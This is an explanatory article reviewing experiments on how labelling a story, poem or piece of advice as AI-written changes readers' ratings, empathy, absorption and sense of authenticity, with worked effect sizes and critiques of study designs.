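# How knowing that AI made a work changes people's emotional response to it

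## The question and how researchers test it

People respond to a story, a poem or a letter partly according to who they think made it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write all three fluently. Psychologists have been measuring how readers respond to an AI label, which is a statement that an AI made the work, whether or not that is true. Ratings usually fall, an effect researchers call a disclosure penalty. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, a summary of 16 experiments from March 2023 to June 2024 that mostly used ChatGPT's writing, reports an average penalty of 6.2 per cent. However, an average rating combines reactions that can vary independently.

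Take a very short story, invented for the purpose:

> My father kept his tide tables in the glovebox. When I sold the car in March, the buyer found them and passed them out to me through the window. I stood in the road and read out high water for the fourteenth, in case Dad still wanted to know.

A hundred people read it under the byline "Helen Marsh". Another hundred read the same three sentences under the byline "an AI".

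Readers can be asked four separate questions about the text. The first is whether it is good. Both groups have the same evidence, so a reader can argue the point by quoting, perhaps to show that the tide tables are well chosen or that the last line tries too hard. The second is whether it moves the reader, who may feel a catch in the throat before forming any opinion about the craft. The third is whether the reader believes someone felt this. Readers who see Helen Marsh's name may well think that her father died, or at least that she has lost somebody, while those who see the AI byline have no reason to think the glovebox ever existed. The fourth is whether the reader values the work enough to keep it or send it to a friend after a funeral. Someone could cry at the AI version, think it well made, and still not send it.

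Readers can separate these questions. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), some participants learned that an AI had generated the parents' stories they were reading. One found the stories "less credible". Another no longer believed that someone had lived through the events, but still found the stories useful as "examples instead of real parent experiences".

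### Changing only the byline

The tide-table example is a label-only experiment, in which everyone gets the same work and only the stated author differs. Researchers assign the bylines at random, so the two groups should be roughly alike in taste, mood and patience. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the byline caused the difference.

The first experiment in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) used this design. Each of its 325 German readers read one of two human-written short stories, about a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Half the readers first saw a note about the supposed author, "Mika J. Baker", born in 1956 and educated at Dartmouth College. The other half saw a note about AI, which traced the term to Dartmouth College in 1956. The notes were closely matched, but readers of the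 AI note also learned that such systems build new stories from the structures of existing ones, so they might have marked the story down for being derivative rather than for coming from a machine.

The wording of labels can also mix the effect of an author's fame with the effect of the author being human. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull anecdote in 99 styles, with versions by GPT-4. They asked 556 people which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. One label credited Queneau and the translator by name and the other credited GPT-4, so the labels set a celebrated author against a product. Haverals and Martin noticed this imbalance and repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the bias toward work labeled as human persisted.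 But the judges in that repeat were AI models, so the study doesn't separate the two effects for human readers.

When a study compares only an AI byline with a human one, researchers can't tell whether the AI byline lowers readers' opinion of a text or the human byline raises it. Haverals and Martin therefore had one group judge the passages without labels, and these readers picked the GPT-4 version 55.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 47.8 per cent with true labels and 61.5 per cent when the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passages carried Queneau's name. The true labels lowered GPT-4's share by about as much as the swapped labels raised it. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also added a group with no author line to what he calls a "pure attribution design".

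Comparing AI writing with human writing is different from testing the effect of a label alone, and the results go out of date faster. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (Shen, DiPaola and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons in June 2023 with GPT-3.5. Readers who did not know who wrote the stories empathised more with the human stories when the AI's stories came from a ready-made stock, but more with the AI's stories when the model wrote them on the spot in reply to the reader's own story. Label-only results don't depend on the quality of a model's prose in this way, though they may well depend on what the public thinks of AI that year.

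### Crossing the real author with the stated one

Some researchers vary both who wrote a text and who the label says wrote it. They show texts by people and texts by an AI, each kind under a human label and under an AI label. This is called a two-by-two design because it gives four combinations.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. People had written 50 of them and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 the other 50. Readers scored from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be to receive the advice. These are the averages from the first of two experiments, leaving out a further group that saw no label:

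| Who really wrote the advice | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Each row shows the same texts under both labels, so the difference across it is the effect of the label. The AI label lowers the score by 0.12 points for the human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's. Within a column the label stays the same, so the difference is the effect of the writing. GPT-4 leads by 0.49 under the human label and 0.39 under the AI label. The diagonal compares human advice and AI advice that are both honestly labelled, as they are in ordinary life. GPT-4's lead there is only 0.27, which is the 0.49 it gains from its writing minus the 0.22 it loses from its label. A study that used only honest labels would find the 0.27 but could not separate these two effects. Shen and colleagues' study had roughly this limitation. They disclosed the true author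 to some readers and not to others, but never put a false label on a text, so nobody read a human story believing that a machine wrote it.

Researchers can also use the table to test for an interaction, which here would mean that the AI label lowers scores more for AI writing than for human writing. The drop was larger for AI writing (0.22) than for human writing (0.12), but Festor and colleagues found that a difference this size could easily arise by chance. The label's overall effect in this experiment also fell short of their strict threshold for reliability.

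One reason may be that many readers didn't take in the label, which can produce the same result as readers not caring who wrote the text. Of 931 people who started, 288 could not correctly recall what the instructions had said about authorship, and Festor and colleagues dropped them. That left 268 readers under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 with none. These uneven numbers suggest that some conditions lost more people than others, which makes the groups less reliably comparable than random assignment is meant to make them. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page, with an icon of a person or a robot. This time the label reliably lowered the overall rating, from 3.91 to 3.60.

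### Measuring the response

Enjoyment is the simplest thing to measure. Readers answer a question such as "How much did you enjoy this piece?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Their rating combines answers to the first two questions about the tide-table story, since people enjoy writing both for its skill and for how it affects them.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines it as an experience in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the story's events. To measure it, researchers ask readers to rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", usually from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), and average the answers. Appel, Gnambs and colleagues, who produced a six-question short form in 2015, describe some of the original statements as cognitive ("I could picture myself in the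 scene") and others as emotional ("The narrative affected me emotionally"). A transportation score can therefore drop because some readers' attention wandered, even if the other readers felt just as much.

State empathy is how much a reader shares, understands and identifies with a narrator's feelings in the moment, as opposed to how empathetic the reader is in general. The usual questionnaire is the State Empathy Scale from 2010, which has 12 statements, four each on sharing feelings, understanding them and identifying with the person. *Translation, psychometric assessment, and adaptation of the state empathy scale* (2026) reproduces it in full. *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) rewords the statements for personal stories, such as "I can feel the narrator's emotions" and "I can see the narrator's point of view".

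But the first statement on the list, "The narrator's emotions are genuine", counts towards the score for shared feeling, although it is about whether someone felt the emotions described. That is the third question about the tide-table story, and an AI label bears on it directly. If the label lowered that one answer by two points and left the other eleven unchanged, the average would fall by 0.17 points, and a researcher could report less empathy from readers who were just as moved. Another statement, "I was fully absorbed", would fit equally well in a transportation questionnaire.

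Finally, perceived authenticity is how far the audience takes a work to be a genuine expression of its maker, though studies ask about it in quite different ways. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), older adults read AI-written health stories and rated whether each "felt authentic in portraying the narrator's experience, everyday life, and emotions". Any convincing piece of fiction could score well on that question, because it doesn't measure whether readers think a real person is expressing themselves. Two studies can therefore both report "authenticity" when only one has asked whether a real person is behind the work.

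### From a difference to an explanation

Since these scales differ in length and in how widely people's answers scatter, researchers convert the gap between two groups into a common unit, Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages, and s is the standard deviation, the typical distance of an individual answer from its group's average. When the groups are about the same size but have different standard deviations, s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2). Across all the labels in Festor and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 with a standard deviation of 0.95, and the human advice averaged 3.58 with a standard deviation of 1.20. So s is about 1.08, and d is 0.44 / 1.08, or 0.41. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow bell curves, a d of 0.41 means that a random rating of GPT-4's advice will be higher than a random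 rating of the human advice about 61 times in 100.

A value of d gives the size of an effect but not its cause. To investigate causes, many of these studies use mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one measured variable accounts for a treatment's effect on another. Suppose the AI byline makes readers less absorbed in the tide-table story, and the researcher suspects this is because they doubt that anyone felt the loss. She also measures how strongly readers believe that someone felt it. She then checks whether the byline changes this belief, and whether the belief is associated with absorption among readers who saw the same byline. If both hold, and the difference in absorption between the bylines shrinks when she compares readers with equal belief, she reports that belief mediates the effect.

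The study's weakness is that it randomly assigned the byline but not readers' belief that the story expressed real feeling. Some readers may have credited the story with real feeling because they already enjoyed it, which would produce much the same results.

### Why a machine's byline might matter

Most explanations of the label's effect start from research on mind perception, which studies the minds people attribute to others, whether or not others have them. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. In each survey on mental capacities, respondents judged which character in a pair had more of one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans.

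The answers fell along two dimensions. Gray and colleagues called one experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. They called the other agency, the capacity to plan and act, which included self-control, memory and thought. Theriault and Young (2014) write that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists recognising other people's emotions mainly under agency. This matters a lot for writing, because people can believe that a machine recognises grief but has never felt it, without contradicting themselves.

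The robot Kismet communicated through facial expressions and babble, so it was very different from a system that writes short stories, and the surveys only ranked characters against each other. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), 28 people rated typical humans higher than typical computers on both agency and experience, by about the same amount.

The same paper shows how to address the weakness of mediation analysis. Gray and Wegner first showed people a video of a robot, either from behind with its wiring visible or from the front with its humanlike face. The face made viewers more uneasy, and a mediation test suggested this was because they credited the robot with more feeling. Gray and Wegner conceded that this was only a correlation, so in the next experiment they manipulated the belief itself. They described a supercomputer to 45 people as merely powerful,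 as able to plan, or as able to feel hunger and fear. On a five-point scale, unease averaged 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the planning one and 3.27 for the feeling one.

Messingschlager and Appel applied this idea to fiction. They reasoned that stories about everyday life draw on the writer's own experience, so readers who think an AI has never felt anything should be less absorbed in a story credited to one. Readers in their first experiment were less absorbed when the story was credited to an AI. But the researchers didn't ask them whether an AI can feel, so the explanation for the drop was still a guess.

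## How much the label lowers ratings of the same writing

The University of Michigan's figure of 6.2 per cent comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before collecting any data, which left them less room to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

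The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024 and mostly followed the same plan. People in the United States signed up through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and each read one poem or short piece of prose. Some readers saw a note crediting the text to ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model", and others saw one crediting it to a person. ChatGPT had written the texts in 15 of the 16 experiments, so the notes crediting a person were false in those 15. In the first five experiments, readers scored creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7. After that, they mainly scored overall appeal.

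### How big is 6.2 per cent?

A text that scores 5.5 under a human byline would lose about a third of a point if its score fell by 6.2 per cent. Raj and colleagues also list the correlation r between the label and each rating, from which Cohen's d follows. When two groups are about the same size,

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

leaving out the minus sign that marks a fall. In the sixth experiment, for example, r was 0.163, so d was 0.33. Across the first 14 experiments d runs from about 0.14 to 0.40, and it averages about 0.25.

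An effect size of d = 0.25 means that about 57% of the time, a random reader who saw the human byline will rate the same writing higher than a random reader who saw the AI byline. With no penalty, this would be 50%.

The label has a small influence on any one reader, and the story's content can matter far more. In one experiment, readers who saw a human byline gave stories about people an average enjoyment rating of 4.98 and stories about aliens 3.31. The AI label lowered the average for stories about people by only 0.33 points.

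The first of these 16 experiments credited its poems to "a poet", and the other 15 credited the text to "a participant in a prior study". Fame therefore can't explain the gap in ratings, as it might when the human author is Raymond Queneau. But none of the experiments had a group that saw no byline, so part of what Raj and colleagues call a penalty for AI could be a boost from crediting the text to a person.

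### An early result with no penalty

By contrast, the same team's first paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the label made no meaningful difference to creativity, quality or enjoyment in either fiction or factual writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans asked ChatGPT for short pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the Mona Lisa, half of them fiction and half factual. They gave each of 1,383 readers one piece and credited it either to ChatGPT or to "an author". With that many readers, a gap of 0.25 would almost certainly have shown up, so the null result was probably not due to chance.

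They then tested poems by ChatGPT, which wrote a first-person and a third-person version for each of three topics: impermanence, regret and memory. The two versions were otherwise almost identical. This time the AI label did lower the scores that 1,342 readers gave (d = 0.18 for creativity and 0.14 for both quality and enjoyment). Nearly all of the fall in enjoyment came from the first-person poems, whose average dropped from 4.99 to 4.58, compared with a drop from 4.68 to 4.64 for the third-person poems.

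Raj and colleagues concluded that readers mind a machine writing as though from personal experience, but not a machine telling a story. This fits research on mind perception, in which people are far more willing to credit machines with planning than with feeling. Their results also suggested that the penalty could fade, as there were signs that the label lowered ratings of first-person poems less among readers who said they knew tools like ChatGPT well.

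Raj and colleagues withdrew this preprint in June 2024. The poem experiment is now the first of the 16 in the 2026 paper. The story experiment appears to be the pilot that they left out of the 6.2 per cent average because some of its samples were non-fiction. They report that including the pilot gives similar results.

### Looking for writing that escapes the penalty

If readers object to a machine writing as if it had lived a human life, the AI label should lower ratings more as the writing becomes more human. Several later experiments tested versions of this idea, but none produced a result that held up.

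One of these experiments repeated the first-person test with prose from GPT-4, a better model than the one that wrote the poems. The AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.43 points for first-person stories and 0.24 points for third-person ones. The drop was larger for first-person writing, as it was with the poems, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. Ratings of creativity and quality showed no sign of such a difference. The third-person stories also had a clear penalty, unlike the third-person poems.

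Emotional tone didn't explain the lower ratings any better. Raj and colleagues made matching poems and prose pieces with a neutral, positive or negative mood to test whether the AI label lowered ratings more for emotional writing. They found weak and inconsistent evidence that it did. The average rating was lower under the AI label in 17 of 18 comparisons (six texts with three ratings each). The exception was the quality rating for the neutral prose.

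The effect of the label seemed more likely to depend on the characters in the story. In an experiment with 2,739 readers, the AI label lowered enjoyment of stories about people from 5.11 to 4.73, but enjoyment of nearly the same stories about aliens barely changed (4.55 and 4.56), perhaps because readers don't expect any writer to know what it is like to be an alien. The team then revised the stories, added some about robots, and repeated the experiment with 3,510 readers. This time the label lowered enjoyment of the alien stories by 0.21 points, and they no longer had the advantage seen in the earlier experiment. Enjoyment of the robot stories fell by only 0.07, which may mean that readers are more lenient when a machine writes about machines, but the smaller drop could also be due to chance.

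Raj and colleagues also asked some readers to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The label lowered the story's appeal by 0.40 points among those judging artistry and by 0.45 among those judging coherence, so the effect was no smaller when readers focused on coherence.

### Changing what readers think of the AI

The next experiments tested whether improving the AI's reputation would reduce the label's effect, without changing the stories. Before reading the story, participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, one about its reasoning abilities, one about quantum computers, or no article. The label lowered appeal by 0.43 points after the article on emotion, 0.33 after the one on quantum computers, and 0.21 with no article. These differences were within the range of chance, but they give no sign that the article on emotion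 reduced the label's effect.

Raj and colleagues also tried making the AI seem more like a person by giving it a name, a gender and a picture. This seemed to backfire at first, because the gap between the human and AI bylines was 0.15 points with plain descriptions and 0.66 with humanised ones. The gap grew partly because the human author got the extra details too, which raised the human author's score. The team then repeated the experiment twice, the second time with even more human language, and the humanising details no longer widened the gap. In the last version, it was 0.28 points with or without them.

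Berg said in Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* that the team was most surprised by "how incredibly 'sticky' this penalty is". That fairly describes the average, but some of these experiments were too small to show that an intervention did nothing. The first repeat of the humanising test had 909 readers in four groups, and the margin of error on the change in the penalty was about 0.30 points either way, nearly as large as the 0.33-point penalty itself. The test therefore could not rule out that adding a picture and a name halved the penalty. The comparison of artistry with coherence is much more convincing because it had 3,590 readers and a margin of error of about 0.17 points on a penalty of 0.45.

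The team found no consistent pattern by age, gender or familiarity with AI tools either. People who knew ChatGPT had seemed more forgiving when rating the poems, but that did not hold generally.

### Prize-winning stories, and writers who used AI

When a test uses ChatGPT's prose, the AI label might simply lead readers to notice real flaws in the writing. To address this, Raj and colleagues used five stories by people in their last experiment, the winners of the *Writer's Digest* short story competition from 2018 to 2022, so the AI bylines were now false. Each of the 1,572 readers saw one story, credited to a participant in an earlier study, to an AI model, or to a participant who had used an AI model.

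The AI byline lowered the appeal of human-written stories by 0.393 points, which is within the range of the drops for stories ChatGPT wrote.

The byline that named a person using AI lowered ratings by 0.390 points, just as much as the byline that named only AI. An earlier experiment with prose written by ChatGPT also found little difference between the two. The average appeal was 5.43 when the byline said a person had used AI as a tool and 5.39 when it named only an AI, compared with 5.80 when it named only a person.

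A likely reason is that "using an AI model" could mean anything from checking the spelling to pasting in the whole story. Deep Paper, a site that summarises research papers, describes an experiment that separated these cases. People actually wrote the texts alone, had AI edit them, or had AI draft them, and only some raters were told which. Disclosing AI editing did little or nothing to the perceived quality of argumentative essays and slightly lowered that of creative stories. Disclosing AI drafting lowered perceived quality much more. If this is right, readers who are told what the AI did can make finer distinctions than the experiments on shared credit suggest.

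### Does the penalty reach readers' feelings?

Ratings of creativity, quality and appeal are mostly judgments of the work. In three of the experiments, Raj and colleagues also asked one question about the reader's emotional response, and others about meaning, authenticity and how much effort had gone into the piece. The table shows how far each rating fell under the AI label, as d values calculated from the correlations.

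| Rating | Stories in first or third person | Stories about people, animals or aliens | The same with robots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Quality | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotional response | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Authenticity | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Effort | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Emotional response falls by about as much as enjoyment does. For the third-person version of a story about a fair, the average estimated from the team's statistical model fell from 4.46 under the human byline to 4.07 under the AI byline. For a story about a grandmother, it fell from 3.98 to 3.39 in the version with human characters. In the version with alien characters, it rose slightly, from 3.12 to 3.23, but this increase did not recur in the second experiment with aliens.

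By these figures, readers who see an AI byline report being moved slightly less, and this difference is much smaller than the difference in how hard they think the author worked. However, how moved they felt was measured with one question, which they answered after reading, while giving their other opinions about the text. Someone who has just decided that a story is worthless might well remember feeling less than they did. A lower rating also doesn't always change what people do. Abel, of Bowdoin College, found that 654 readers rated a story lower when it carried an AI label but were just as willing to pay to finish it.

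### The case for authenticity

Raj and colleagues think the AI label lowers ratings because it makes a story seem less authentic. Readers doubt that a machine's story genuinely expresses anything, so they value it less. The researchers base this explanation on a series of mediation analyses.

The first repeat of the humanising experiment shows how the sums work. With a plain byline, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.333 points. It also lowered authenticity by 0.573 points. Among readers who saw the same byline, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.588 extra points of appeal. Multiplying the two gives the part of the fall that runs through authenticity:

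0.573 × 0.588 = 0.337

Among readers who found the story equally authentic, the byline made almost no difference to the ratings.

The team reports the same result for every experiment in which they measured authenticity, but their own tables show at least one exception. In the first experiment with alien characters, the AI label still lowered creativity ratings after they accounted for authenticity. The pattern is still consistent overall, and it helps explain the results for shared credit. Saying that a person had used AI lowered authenticity ratings by 0.58 points, almost as much as naming AI alone, which lowered them by 0.62.

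Authenticity is far from the only belief that can account for the whole penalty. In the experiment on artistry and coherence, readers' liking for the author and their rating of how well the author understood human feelings each accounted for all of it when taken alone. In other experiments, the same was true of how meaningful the story seemed, or how capable of emotion the author seemed. These can't all be separate causes that each explain the entire third of a point. Several of them may be different ways of asking readers roughly the same thing, whether they liked the piece. Liking for the author, for instance, had a correlation of 0.78 with the appeal of the story.

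When Raj and colleagues compared readers who thought equal effort had gone into a first- or third-person story, the AI label appeared to raise creativity ratings by 0.36 points. Most people think a machine makes little effort, so readers who gave an AI-labelled story a high score for effort were unusual, and may well have done so because the story impressed them. The comparison sets these enthusiasts against ordinary readers of a human-labelled story, so it doesn't show that people prefer AI stories once they believe the AI has tried hard.

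The same problem could affect authenticity, since readers could rate a story as less authentic because it bored them. Raj and colleagues reply that authenticity is still associated with higher ratings after they control for all the other beliefs they measured. This is a reasonable argument against the rival explanations they list, but it doesn't show whether the sense of authenticity or the liking came first.

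In the humanising experiments, the name and the picture did not shrink the penalty, but they also hardly changed how authentic the stories seemed. In the first repeat, the change was about a hundredth of a point. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether authenticity causes the penalty. Settling that would take an experiment that changes only how authentic a story seems.

The articles about AI's abilities come closer to a proper test, although they concern a different belief. In mediation analyses from several other experiments, readers' views of how capable of emotion the author was had accounted for the penalty. Here the team tried to change those views directly, and the penalty remained. This is only weak evidence against the mediation analyses, because the article on emotion changed readers' views too little to offset the effect of the byline. Its readers rated AI's emotional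 abilities about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than readers of the other two articles did, while switching the byline from a person to an AI in the next experiment changed the author's rating for emotional ability by 1.2 points.

A study could instead tell every reader that an AI wrote the story, and tell half of them that the AI had based it on a real woman's diary of her father's last year. If that half found the story more authentic and also rated it higher, the team's explanation would be much stronger. Even then, they might have rated it higher just because the diary was true.

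### AI judges prefer human bylines too

Under the authenticity account, readers want contact with another person. Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style* suggests that something less personal may also be involved. Matching passages to a style involves much less feeling than saying which one you like, yet swapping the authors' names still changed GPT-4's share of the choices by 13.7 percentage points.

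Haverals and Martin gave the same task to a panel of language models. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) reports that the models' bias towards passages labelled as human-written was 2.5 times as strong as the human readers'. That would be a swing of about 34 percentage points for the models.

The models learned to judge writing from text that people had produced, so the simplest explanation is that they picked up a common assumption that human writing is better and machine writing is a copy of it. That assumption is enough by itself to produce the bias in a language model. It could also explain part of the bias in people. A reader might mark down an AI's story because they assume AI stories are poor, even if they didn't miss any sense of human contact while reading it.

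This would also help explain why Raj and colleagues found that the label lowered ratings of coherence as much as ratings of artistry. If the label only took away the feeling of meeting another mind, it should lower coherence ratings less.

### When readers prefer the AI's writing

None of this measures how well AI writes. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj said the team's study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

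In a *Judgment and Decision Making* study, Deena Skolnick Weisberg's team at Villanova University used short stories to test the effects of both the writing and the label. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The label named either a human or an AI author and was sometimes false.

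Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the human ones for quality and engagement, but they also gave higher ratings to whichever stories they believed a person had written. The AI's writing raised its ratings while the AI label lowered them, as with GPT-4's break-up advice in Festor and colleagues' experiment.

The finding about the writing is less certain than the finding about the label, because it rests on three stories by people and three by a machine. With three different human writers, the result could have been the opposite. The finding about the label doesn't depend on the choice of writers, because it compares reactions to the same story.

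The team also tested whether readers could tell human stories from AI ones without a label. In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. The German news agency dpa headlined its report *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), which fits the 52 per cent. The 40 per cent is odder, because guessing would be right about half the time. Those readers may well have noticed a difference between the stories but drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps by taking the more polished one for the human's. People who read a lot of fiction did no better than others, but people who often used AI did better.

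This helps explain the effect of the label, since readers seldom have any other way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. If they could tell from the prose, a false byline would convince no one, and swapping the names would have little effect on ratings.

Weisberg's team also found that participants who viewed AI favourably gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label than sceptics did. Raj and colleagues had looked for a similar link with people's familiarity with AI tools and found nothing consistent. People's approval of AI may therefore affect their ratings more than their experience with it does.

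## Whether readers become less absorbed in the story

Absorption happens while people read a story, whereas enjoyment and appeal are opinions they mostly form after finishing it. Someone absorbed in the tide-table story pictures the glovebox and the road, and for a few seconds doesn't think about Helen Marsh or AI. If a byline prevents this, it changes the experience of reading as well as the score readers give the story afterwards.

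### How a byline could get in the way

Messingschlager and Appel expect readers to become less absorbed in a story when they learn that an AI wrote it. In their account, readers think the AI has never been in the situation it describes, so they expect the characters to behave implausibly and watch for mistakes. This leaves them less attention for picturing the scene, and a scene they picture only faintly is less likely to move them.

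In the tide-table story, readers might become less absorbed at the first sentence. A reader who sees Helen Marsh's byline may simply picture the inside of an old car, while one who sees the AI byline may stop picturing it and wonder whether people really keep tide tables in a glovebox, or whether the detail is there because stories about grief usually contain an object like that.

Research unrelated to AI supports parts of this account. Messingschlager and Appel cite a 2020 study by Tiede and Appel in which negative reviews made people less absorbed in a story, so low expectations alone can reduce absorption. Absorption and scrutiny also seem to interfere with each other. According to the theory behind *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention*, people caught up in a story are less able and less motivated to scrutinise it. An AI byline might make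 readers scrutinise the story first, which would leave them less absorbed.

### Six stories by human writers

Messingschlager and Appel ran their two experiments before ChatGPT came out (a journal accepted their paper seven months earlier, in April 2022), so most participants had probably never knowingly read a story by an AI. People wrote all six stories used in the experiments.

In one of the two stories for German readers, a dying woman makes her partner promise to go on living. In the other, a couple oversleep and rush to catch a taxi to the airport. Readers averaged 4.91 on the seven-point transportation questionnaire if they had seen the note about a human author and 4.35 if they had seen the note about AI (d = 0.45). That difference is nearly twice the average in Raj and colleagues' experiments. Messingschlager and Appel had excluded 71 people who couldn't recall the supposed author,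 so the result covers only readers who remembered it.

In the second experiment, 489 Americans each read the opening of one of four published stories. Two were contemporary fiction, about a dancer working in a restaurant and an Italian family squabbling over dinner. The other two were science fiction, about a sentient robot in a museum and a woman who meets a robot spider in a wasteland.

| Stories | Human byline | AI byline | Drop |
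|---|---|---|---|
| Last goodbye (Germany) | 4.65 | 4.08 | 0.57 |
| Late for a flight (Germany) | 5.17 | 4.64 | 0.53 |
| Contemporary fiction (US) | 5.35 | 4.54 | 0.81 |
| Science fiction (US) | 4.97 | 4.67 | 0.30 |

Messingschlager and Appel give d as 0.45 for the American contemporary fiction and 0.17 for the science fiction. Those figures come from treating each comparison as if it had involved all 489 readers, when it involved only about half of them. For the actual number of readers, the formula from the first section gives 0.64 and 0.24.

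The paper reports no significant difference for science fiction, where the drop of 0.30 points narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). But the margin of error is about 0.31 points either way, so the true drop could be zero or as large as the drop for the German stories. The evidence that the genres differ is a little stronger, since a gap this large between the two drops would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

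The author notes are a weak point in both experiments. In English, the note about AI was nearly 100 words long and the one about the human author fewer than 30. Messingschlager and Appel acknowledge this and say they have no indication that length mattered. The content seems a bigger problem, because the AI note made AI's stories sound derivative and gave faint praise, saying that researchers had made "some progress" in the area. But the wording can't easily explain the difference between genres, because readers of both genres saw the same notes.

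### An odd result about unease

The German readers who saw the AI note reported slightly less unease (2.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.26), although Messingschlager and Appel had also predicted that a story by an AI would make them more uneasy. The difference was barely statistically significant.

The researchers suggested, after seeing the result, that people were reporting how uneasy the plot made them. This is plausible because the readers who were more absorbed also felt more uneasy. The story about the couple late for the airport also caused more unease than the one about the dying woman, as one would expect if the rush was putting readers on edge. In that case, the AI note weakened a feeling that the story produced. Disapproval of AI would not explain the result well, since a reader who disliked machine authorship would have had reason to report more unease, not less.

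The AI note made no reliable difference to how willing people were to share the story. But willingness was low under both bylines (an average of 1.79 out of 5), so it could not have fallen much.

### Does science fiction escape because nobody has lived it?

If readers are less absorbed in an AI's story because the AI hasn't lived through anything like it, then a human author should lose the advantage when the story is about something nobody has experienced, such as meeting a robot spider. Messingschlager and Appel prefer a slightly different explanation, that readers associate AI with science fiction. Readers may credit an AI with knowing about robots and future technology, and so expect it to write about them well.

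The averages fit the first idea somewhat better. Under the AI byline, science fiction was only 0.13 points more absorbing than contemporary fiction, which could easily be chance. Under the human byline, contemporary fiction was ahead by 0.38 points. Most of the difference between the genres therefore comes from how well contemporary fiction did under the human byline, rather than from any special trust in AI to write about machines. However, the two contemporary excerpts may simply have been more gripping.

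Other results count against the idea. Raj and colleagues' stories about aliens, which describe events no human author has lived through either, showed no penalty in one experiment but did in the next. The German story about a farewell was penalized no more than the one about a dash for the airport, although writing about a deathbed promise seems to depend far more on having loved somebody than writing about a broken alarm clock does. That comparison has a margin of error of about half a point, so it rules out only a very large difference.

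Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared many more kinds of writing. GPT-4o wrote 18 texts, from an encyclopedia entry to a letter to a friend in hospital. Each of 261 people in Japan read four of the texts and rated each one's supposed author, then rated the author again after learning that an AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text. Ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing, which fits the idea that readers mind most when they expect a text to come from somebody's own life. But the ratings covered traits such as the author's trustworthiness and warmth, and did not measure absorption. The study also put its science fiction passage in the same category as a passage from a novel and a prose poem, so it can't show whether science fiction is a special case.

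The genre difference rests on two excerpts of each kind, and both science fiction excerpts had robots as characters. Historical fiction would make a better test. No living author has served in a Roman legion, but a story about a homesick legionary is full of ordinary human feeling and has no robots in it. If the AI label hardly reduced readers' absorption in such a story, that would suggest the label's effect depends on whether any author could have been there. If the label reduced absorption as much as it does for a story about a family dinner, the AI's lack of human feeling would be the more likely explanation.

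If low expectations of AI cause the drop in absorption, as Messingschlager and Appel propose, people who think highly of AI should lose less. But in the American experiment, people's attitude to AI made no reliable difference to the size of the drop, and neither did openness to experience or a liking for technology in the German one. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because someone can admire AI in general and still expect it to write bad fiction. Messingschlager and Appel didn't ask readers in either experiment what they expected of the story, because the question might have changed how people read it.

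### Picking the story apart

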